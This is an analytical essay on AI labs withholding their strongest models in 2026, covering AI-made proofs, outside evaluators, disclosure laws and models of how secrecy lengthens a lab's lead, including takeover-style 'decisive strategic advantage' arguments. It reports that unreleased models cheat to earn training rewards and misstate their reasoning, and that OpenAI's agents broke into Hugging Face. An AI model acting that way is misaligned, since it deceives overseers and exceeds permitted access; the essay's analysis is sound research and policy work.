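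OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross and let them decide when to publish it. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee said on 10 November that it was satisfied. Its members had checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem, but said they did "not claim to fully understand" the written proof. They published the code, which is about a million lines long, but withheld the proof until late November, when they released it in response to criticism.

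| Result | Finished | Announced | Open to outside readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | not disclosed | 8 September | 8 September |
| 722 manuscripts | many by late September | September | 6 October |
| Yang–Mills | 9 September | 26 October | code by mid-November, written proof in late November |
| Riemann hypothesis (Anthropic) | about 16 November | 20 November | code on 20 November, no conventional paper at first |

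The committee argued that it had a responsibility to check the work before distributing it. But OpenAI had made its claims about the result public, and for a month nobody outside could examine them, which weakens that defence. OpenAI had also said that the work included a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particle physics. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the same blog, calls that description fraudulent because the theory in the manuscript has no Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model. The post is openly hostile to OpenAI, but readers could now check its objection.

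The delay may not have protected much of a lead either. Two other mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Ethan Sussman, had been publicly posting their own work on Yang–Mills. They said they also had an existence proof, though it ran to tens of thousands of unchecked pages.

### What a checked proof shows

On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude, and the last entry in his timeline is from 16 November, so the finished result stayed secret for about four days (IBTimes UK, *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?*, 2026). He published 17 million lines of Lean code and promised a readable explanation later. Within a day, two independent groups reported "full confidence" that the code was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous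 Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

Outsiders can therefore verify something an AI system has done without access to the system, whereas most claims about unreleased models can't be checked at all. But a computer checks only that the steps follow from one another, and people still have to check that the code proves what its owner claims. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code didn't match the paper published with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution. OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs.

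A correct proof also doesn't show how much help the model had. OpenAI said that nearly every October manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results (Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Sutherland was among those who ran the Riemann code successfully, so he has no objection to AI proofs as such.

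### Evidence about the unreleased models

Axios reported on 24 November that OpenAI and Anthropic have models far more capable than the ones they sell. The report relies on several kinds of evidence, some more trustworthy than others.

| Evidence | What it covers | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Company statements | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Anthropic delayed pre-training of a recent model to strengthen security. | How capable the withheld models are |
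| Unnamed sources | The unreleased models are far ahead of the public ones. They increasingly cheat to earn rewards in training, and some give false accounts of their reasoning. | Test scores, how often this happens, and which models do it |
| Results that outsiders checked | The Riemann proof and many of the October proofs pass a computer check. | Which model did the work, with how much help and at what cost |

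Axios had more than two dozen sources, so the gap is unlikely to be invented. Yeni Şafak repeats Axios's claim that Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude. If that is right, the checked proof supports the claim of a large gap in mathematics, but it doesn't show that the model is far ahead at other work. Some of Axios's sources want their companies to stop training new models, which gives them a reason to stress how powerful the existing ones are.

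Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had announced by late November that it would stop releasing its best models (Infobae, *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean*, 2026).

### System cards and outside evaluators

Companies usually publish a system card with a new model. The card gives safety test results and describes the model's safeguards, but seldom explains how to build the model. The company chooses the tests and the publication date. Google, for example, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short card about three weeks later.

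Outside evaluators can check what a company writes about itself if the company gives them access and lets them publish. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* reported in October that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Its unnamed sources said the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Under one proposal, company staff would watch the evaluators work.

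Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions but confirmed that it wanted to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. A contract that Reuters saw bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, which gives the company a lot of power if it also decides what counts as confidential.

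Soon afterwards, Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators get less access, and those with the least need approval to publish. Even METR can't see the design of Anthropic's models, so the arrangement can show outsiders whether a hidden model is dangerous but not how it works.

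An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may also censor itself. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI removed confidential information from their report. The investigators also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they admitted that, when making their decisions, they had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting evaluators after an accident.

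### What the law makes companies disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report on it, though they may remove trade secrets from both. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in models they use only internally. This last duty is unusual because it covers unreleased models, but the summaries go to officials, not the public.

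New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation that regulators can request. Its duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the European market, and it exempts research before that point. A company that never sells a model may therefore have to disclose little about it in Europe.

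None of these laws requires developers to publish their methods. They can help officials learn sooner that a dangerous model exists, but they give rivals very little to copy.

### OpenAI's pre-training figures

In November 2026, OpenAI voluntarily published measurements that companies normally treat as secret. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, tracks how well each of its models predicts text after pre-training. The measure, log-perplexity, is

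$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

where *N* is the number of tokens in the test text and *p* is the probability that the model gave to each correct token after seeing the ones before it. A lower score is better. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 (40%), and the model that began to solve famous mathematical problems scored about 0.76 (47%). These steps look small, and Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects further major abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and wants labs to agree on scores that none will go below until they can monitor such models better.

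He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Pre-training then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. The graph also includes an internal model that scores clearly better than GPT-6.2. This is OpenAI's own evidence that it has a stronger model than it sells, although the graph doesn't show what the difference means in practice.

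Outsiders can't reproduce the figures, because OpenAI measured them on its private code. Comparing companies would also be difficult, since each divides text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. OpenAI itself changed how it divides text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have distorted the graph. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no comparable figures from other laboratories. The essay shows how fast one company has progressed but reveals almost nothing about its methods.

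### Academic studies of older models

Academics often study a weaker model even when a stronger one is publicly available. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Where they could, they compared the models in each paper with the best one the public could use at the time of the test. The median paper was 10.45 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or roughly eight months of progress at the recent pace of about 15 points a year. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

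That figure may be too high. Only 746 of the papers with usable scores gave the date of their tests, and their median gap was 3.52 points, or less than three months. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the date, and an estimate that is too late makes the gap look wider. But authors who record their dates may take more care to test recent models.

Part of the gap comes from using a cheaper model when the same company offers a better one. Settings also matter, but only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on. About half of the abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor who reads that "AI" fails at diagnosis may be reading about a small, old model with its reasoning turned off. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests, so they can't tell how many of the conclusions would change with a better model.

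Their comparison also includes only models the public could use. If the companies' internal models are as far ahead as Axios's sources claim, the academic literature is further behind the true frontier than any of these figures indicate.

### Tao's warning

Outside researchers may also start to hide their work from AI companies. OpenAI says it used its model on the Millennium Prize problems, and spent millions of dollars on computing, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one (Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). LeCun would predict this, since the news that a solution existed was enough to get a rival started. It also shows how quickly a company with a powerful model can start working on somebody else's problem.

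Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working with Alpöge on problems of this kind. He suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which the company denied. He said some younger mathematicians now fear that they helped the companies overtake them by using AI tools in their research, and may talk less about that research in public.

Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, gave a more general warning in September, quoted in Willison (2026). Tao argued that good open problems are a limited resource, and that even a rumour that someone is working on one can now prompt a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has developed. Mathematicians therefore have a reason to stop sharing promising directions, which he said would "reverse centuries of traditions of open science".

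AI companies would also lose if mathematicians kept unfinished work private. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s and left unfinished. A mathematician with a similar programme today might keep it private until it was complete, and until then neither OpenAI's models nor anyone else could build on it.

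## Could one laboratory lengthen its lead by keeping its advances to itself?

An AI laboratory that keeps its advances secret can still use all public research, so it can combine that research with advances that nobody else has. Whether its lead keeps growing depends on how fast its secrets get out.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's forecast of a "fast, local increase in capability". He meant that a single AI would improve itself, use that improvement to improve itself again, and leave everyone else far behind within weeks or hours.

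In *Two draft papers*, a 2006 mailing-list message, Hanson named two conditions for a laboratory to lengthen its lead by keeping its advances to itself. Its AI would need a far more effective way of producing knowledge, and knowledge would have to move vastly more easily inside the AI than between it and the outside world. Hanson thought this possible but saw no reason to expect it. People already share ideas within their own heads far more easily than with others, yet most innovation comes from ideas that pass between people, because one person invents so little compared with the whole economy.

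Hanson's essay "Shared AI Wins" is part of his book-length debate with Yudkowsky. He accepted that AI systems have great difficulty using each other's knowledge, but argued that groups of systems that overcame this difficulty would be more likely to make new discoveries.

Today most developers build on the same transformer design, so an idea that improves one model will often improve another. Company policy now limits sharing more than technical differences do. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* noted that trade secrets were multiplying, yet Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had kept overtaking each other all year. If Hanson is right, we would expect such close competition if the companies were sharing their advances, but they say they aren't.

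### Kokotajlo's argument

In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo responds to an objection much like Hanson's, that a project could lengthen its lead only by producing more innovations than the rest of the world combined. He accepts that no project is likely to do this, but says a project wouldn't need to.

In his model, each project can use every public advance plus whatever it has discovered and hidden. Public advances help everyone equally, so the project with the most hidden advances leads. Its lead grows as long as it accumulates hidden advances faster than any single rival does, even if its rivals together discover far more, because they don't share their secrets.

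Hidden advances still get out through leaks, spies and products that others can copy. Kokotajlo argued that this spread would not speed up as much as research. Even if AI made research 10 to 100 times faster, he expected the same kinds of people to work in the same kinds of institutions and use much the same internet. He also did not expect investors to demand profits 10 to 100 times sooner. A laboratory could therefore keep a lead of several months, with much more progress in each month.

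He looked at military history to judge how much such a lead would matter. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress would take between 3.6 months and three years. A lead that long might give a project a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could take over the world if it chose to. He put the chance of some project gaining this ability at 30% or more.

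Most of the leads that outsiders measured in 2026 are too short to meet Kokotajlo's threshold, which is equal to 30 years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. A two-month lead, roughly what separates the big American laboratories, would meet it only if progress were 180 times as fast as it was then. A six-month lead would need progress 60 times as fast. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leader's advantage shrinks from a year to six months, which he compares to 15 to 150 years of progress at the old pace. At 10 to 100 times that pace, six months equal 5 to 50 years, so only the upper part of the range meets the threshold.

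Kokotajlo recalls that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs still got blueprints and expertise past customs officials. But he argues that an entire economy leaks much more than an AI project does.

### What the gap settles at

Let *G* be the number of advances that the leader has and the follower lacks. Each month the leader makes *a* hidden advances and the follower makes *b*. The follower also obtains a share *d* of the gap, by whatever route. Then

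$$\text{monthly change in }G=(a-b)-dG$$

As the gap grows, more advances leak each month. The gap stops growing when the leaks cancel the leader's gain:

$$G^{*}=\frac{a-b}{d}$$

Suppose the rest of the field publishes 7 advances a month, the leader makes 3 hidden ones, the follower makes 2 hidden ones, and 10% of the gap between them leaks to the follower each month. Before leaks, the leader gains one advance a month on the follower, so the gap settles at 10 advances, where the monthly leak equals that gain. The leader moves forward by 10 advances a month, 7 public and 3 of its own, so its lead time is one month, although it makes only a quarter of the field's 12 monthly advances.

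If all research becomes ten times faster and the leaking share stays at 10%, the gap settles at 100 advances. The leader then makes 100 advances a month, so its lead is still one month, but that month contains ten times as many advances as before. The other cases below show how this result depends on what else speeds up.

| Case | Public advances | Leader's hidden | Follower's hidden | Share leaking | Settled gap | Lead time |
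|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 7 | 3 | 2 | 10% | 10 | 1 month |
| Leaks halve | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5% | 20 | 2 months |
| All research ten times faster | 70 | 30 | 20 | 10% | 100 | 1 month |
| All research and leaks ten times faster | 70 | 30 | 20 | 100% | 10 | 3 days |
| Only the leader's hidden research ten times faster | 7 | 30 | 2 | 10% | 280 | 7½ months |

All rates are monthly. Even a leak rate of 100% would not close the gap by the end of the month, because the leader keeps making new advances.

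The table shows the gap after it has settled, which takes time. When all research first becomes ten times faster, the leader is still only 10 advances ahead, and the follower can now cover that distance in about three days instead of a month. The lead then recovers as new secrets accumulate, but with a 10% leak rate it reaches only about 15 days after six months and 22 days after a year. If the fast period is short, it may end before the lead recovers.

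Kokotajlo later added a note to his essay saying that his original argument contained "a big mistake". He came to think that when many projects speed up together, a strong force automatically works against any one of them gaining a decisive advantage. The temporary collapse of the lead in this example is one way that can happen.

The formula also shows why close competition is weak evidence about secrecy. The gap is small if secrets leak quickly, but also if *a* and *b* are nearly equal, even when nothing leaks. In spring 2026, thezvi wrote in *AI #162* that the continued parity between leading models needed an explanation. Three companies that are equally good at inventing would look much the same from outside as three that keep stealing each other's ideas.

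### A similar model of two countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses almost the same equation to study how long two rival powers could keep an agreement to pause AI development. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader moves at a steady speed, the gap settles at the difference between the leader's speed and the speed of the follower's own research, divided by the share of the gap that the follower closes by learning.

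Gan sets that share at 10.6% a month, close to the 10% in the worked example, but nobody has measured either figure. Gan chose 10.6% to make the model match the assumptions that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Both assumptions come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that Kokotajlo directs, according to Lawfare. The paper therefore isn't independent evidence for Kokotajlo's view.

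The model does explain why catching up can take twice as long as the original lead. A follower that is far behind has a lot to copy, but less and less as it gets closer, until it has to rely mostly on its own research. If *u* is the ratio of copied progress to independent progress when the leader stops, and δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes by copying each month, the time it needs is

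$$T=\frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}$$

If the lead is six months and catching up takes 12 months, *u* is about 3.9, so the follower initially gets about 80% of its progress from the leader. Gan's full model, in which research also accelerates, gives 81%.

Even with so much copying, halving the copying rate lengthens the catch-up time only from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. In the table, by contrast, halving the leaks doubles the lead. Secrecy has a much smaller effect here because Gan's leader has stopped making new advances. When a leader keeps making them, better secrecy also lets the new advances accumulate.

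Kokotajlo now recommends openness between governments. In *AI 2040*, a policy plan he wrote with many others, the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to prevent a race, according to Lawfare. Neither country could then accumulate many hidden advances, provided that inspectors could find them.

### Will leaks speed up too?

Kokotajlo said he wasn't very confident about leaks, because new AI tools might make spying easier or harder. The leader in the worked example ends up three days ahead if the leaking share rises as fast as the pace of research, and ten days ahead if research becomes ten times faster but the leaking share only triples.

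If a constant share of the gap leaks each month, the number of leaks rises as the gap grows. When research is ten times faster and the gap has grown to 100 advances, 10 advances leak every month, compared with one before. If leaks stayed at one a month, the gap would keep growing. Kokotajlo's argument therefore requires a laboratory to keep losing the same proportion of its secrets, not the same number.

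Some recent breaches could have exposed a great deal at once. In one week in spring 2026, the public learned of Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model, and the full source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, leaked. thezvi reports in *AI #192* that in October friendly hackers used weaknesses in other companies' software to get into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging system where its staff do much of their work. Someone who copies years of messages takes most of the hidden stock, however long it took to build. The formula's smooth leak rate doesn't account for such a theft, which could end a lead within weeks if the thief also had enough chips.

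### Can a laboratory afford not to sell?

A company that doesn't sell its best model needs another source of money. Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind had never made a profit and was costing its parent company something like a billion dollars a year. He thought a leading project could run on investors' money for about five years.

Investors have since provided even more money. OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in spring 2026, and Anthropic arranged $63 billion of debt in October to pay for AI chips, according to thezvi. But the leading companies also need much more money than before. Anthropic now has public shareholders, which makes it harder for the company to go several years without showing results.

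Lost income can cancel the benefit of secrecy. Suppose withholding the best model reduces the leaking share from 10% to 4%, but the leader, with less revenue, buys fewer chips and makes 2.4 hidden advances a month instead of 3. The gap is then (2.4 − 2)/0.04 = 10 advances, the same as before, and the leader's customers have a worse product.

A laboratory could compromise by selling an older model and keeping the newest one for research. This would bring in some revenue while giving rivals only the older model's outputs to copy. But the price of the older model will fall if competitors sell something just as good.

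### Rivals that work together

AI companies could respond to a secretive leader by pooling their knowledge and refusing to share it with the leader, as countries could have done during the Industrial Revolution. In the worked example, two followers that each make 2 hidden advances a month would have 4 between them, more than the leader's 3. If their secrets leaked at the same rate as the leader's, they would end up 10 advances ahead. If both followers made one of the same advances each month, they would have only 3 between them and would draw level with the leader.

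The leader would be hurt even more if its rivals also stopped publishing, because its strategy of reading everything and publishing nothing works only while others still publish. If 4 of the 7 public advances had come from those rivals, the leader would gain 6 advances a month instead of 10.

Kokotajlo replies that an AI coalition would be harder to run than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends more on a few exceptional people talking face to face. Companies would also have to show their most valuable secrets to competitors, who might then leave the coalition with them. He adds that a successful coalition would itself be a project that could gain a decisive advantage. This supports his claim that somebody might gain one, but it doesn't show that the laboratory that started out ahead would keep its lead.

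### Ideas and compute

The formula treats all advances as equally easy to use, but some are useful only with a huge amount of compute. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought the importance of compute was the biggest surprise for someone who had followed Yudkowsky's reasoning. The estimates by Mertens and colleagues also suggest that compute is important.

In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind and learns nothing from the leader, but has as much research compute, would catch up in 4.4 months if the leader paused. The original follower, which copies heavily but has much less compute, would take 12 months.

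A secret can also lose value while it stays safe. In Gan's model, both countries' stocks of chips double every six months, even during an agreed pause. If the follower breaks the agreement at the start, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits two years, the gap in capability is the same, but it needs only 5.7 months because it has more chips for repeating the missing research.

But ideas can partly replace chips, and a laboratory with plenty of both can use its compute to find more ideas. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress at a given level of capability. If that is roughly right, a leader with better ideas could stay ahead of a competitor with somewhat more chips, but not one with ten times as many.

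### A secret acceleration inside one company

So far the leader's research speed has not depended on its secrets. But an AI company's hidden advances include better AI, which can help with the next round of research. Suppose each advance in the gap lets the leader make *c* extra hidden advances a month. The equation becomes

$$\text{monthly change in }G=(a-b)-(d-c)G$$

If *c* is smaller than *d*, the gap still settles, but at a higher level. With *c* = 0.05 in the worked example, it settles at 20 advances instead of 10. If *c* is larger than *d*, the gap keeps growing. With *c* = 0.15, a gap of 10 grows to about 35 after a year and about 80 after two. The result depends on whether a typical secret adds to the leader's research faster than it leaks. Nobody has measured *c*, and it would probably fall as the easiest improvements ran out.

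A company might want to keep such an acceleration secret to stop rivals from redoubling their efforts, to avoid attracting spies, or to escape government control. It might also find secrecy easier than before. A few people could direct thousands of AI agents, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers, and the company could monitor the agents' work and erase their memories. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki sees keeping people involved in automated research as the key question. The data centres would already be running, and a satellite photograph can't show whether the chips are serving customers or doing research.

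However, a company in the middle of such an acceleration would still need money, and most investors want to see products and customers. Foreign intelligence services would be watching. The remaining staff would understand how important the project was, which would give them a stronger reason to speak up. The two dozen sources behind Axios's November report were harder to dismiss than a lone employee, whose warning might sound like another exaggerated claim about AI. The sources disclosed no methods, but news of an acceleration alone could make rivals speed up as well.

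How fast research will accelerate is also uncertain. In lectures presented in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano predicts much faster progress within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it already has mathematics. Christiano helped invent a standard method of training chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he was speaking for himself. His prediction concerns the whole field, so it doesn't imply that one company will pull away.

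Anthropic's own measurements are among the few public figures on this. The company reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. It also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. These results are compatible. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work instantly and people do the rest as slowly as before, then

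$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{1-f}$$

If Claude leads 26% of the work (*f* = 0.26), research would go 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to lead 50% of the work to double the pace, and 90% to make research ten times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps people with work it doesn't lead, or lower, because people have to supervise the work it does lead. The 26% is also uncertain, because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

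If Anthropic were the leader in the worked example and its hidden research became 1.35 times faster while the follower's stayed at the same speed, its lead would eventually grow from one month to almost two. If both sped up equally, the lead would grow to only about 1.2 months. So Anthropic's figures are evidence against a runaway acceleration in August 2026, but not against a later one, because equal increases in *f* speed research up more as *f* rises. Raising *f* from 26% to 36% would increase the speed-up from 1.35 to about 1.56, while raising it from 80% to 90% would double the speed-up from 5 to 10.

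### Rediscovery by AI

AI might also help rivals discover what the leader is hiding. Joshua Achiam was OpenAI's chief futurist in February (OpenAI, *Event Replay*, 2026) but had left that position by November. In a talk published on 13 November, he argued that secrecy would become a less effective defence. According to ITmedia's *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない*, a Japanese article about the talk, this is because a rival can use AI to develop the same technology itself instead of stealing it.

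Kokotajlo's reply to the objection about spies doesn't answer this one. When research speeds up, spies may not work any faster, but rivals rediscover hidden results faster, because rediscovery is itself research. Suppose that half of the 10% leaking share in the worked example comes from people and half from rediscovery. If all research becomes ten times faster, the share from people stays at 5% but the share from rediscovery rises to 50%. The gap then settles at about 18 advances, and the lead falls from a month to five or six days.

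The argument depends on the rival having AI about as good as the leader's. If the leader's best research model is unreleased, rivals must search with weaker ones. In the extreme case, only the leader's hidden research speeds up, and the lead grows to more than seven months (last row of the table). Rediscovery is therefore a bigger threat when laboratories are already close, or when a secret is old enough that rivals' current models can find it.

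A laboratory that kept its method secret could not sue a rival just for rediscovering it. Mondaq's *Patents Or Trade Secrets* explains that trade-secret protection doesn't prevent independent development or lawful reverse engineering. A patent can, but the inventor has to publish the invention first. AI may also weaken trade-secret protection. John F. Marsh, a trade-secrets lawyer, says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026) that because AI can process large amounts of data, more information will become too easy to obtain to qualify for legal protection. The National Law Review warns that courts may consider a secret too easy to obtain if AI can deduce it from public clues.

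Sometimes a leak is hard to distinguish from a rediscovery. Mondaq's *AI And Trade Secret Protection* describes an engineer who changes jobs without taking any files, tells an AI system what they remember about the old employer's design, data and failures, and gets back a working approximation of the original. The new employer would have avoided at least some of the failed experiments that made the original expensive.

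ITmedia says that AI has already reached unpublished scientific findings independently. A dispute from September 2026 shows how hard that is to establish. Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Tristan Buckmaster's suspicion about OpenAI's model also raised the question of whether an AI had reached a finding independently.

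If Claude used the group's findings, the case is an example of a leak, and Anthropic's announcement overstated what Claude had contributed. But Claude doesn't automatically have access to one user's conversations when it talks to another. Anthropic would have had to train Claude on the group's messages, or the findings must have reached the people or systems involved in some other way. The group's account alone doesn't show that either happened. Claude might have found the same thing from public data, in which case the Copenhagen researchers lost their lead to an independent rediscovery. To find out, researchers could give the same problem and public data to a version of Claude that Anthropic had finished training before the group first shared its results.
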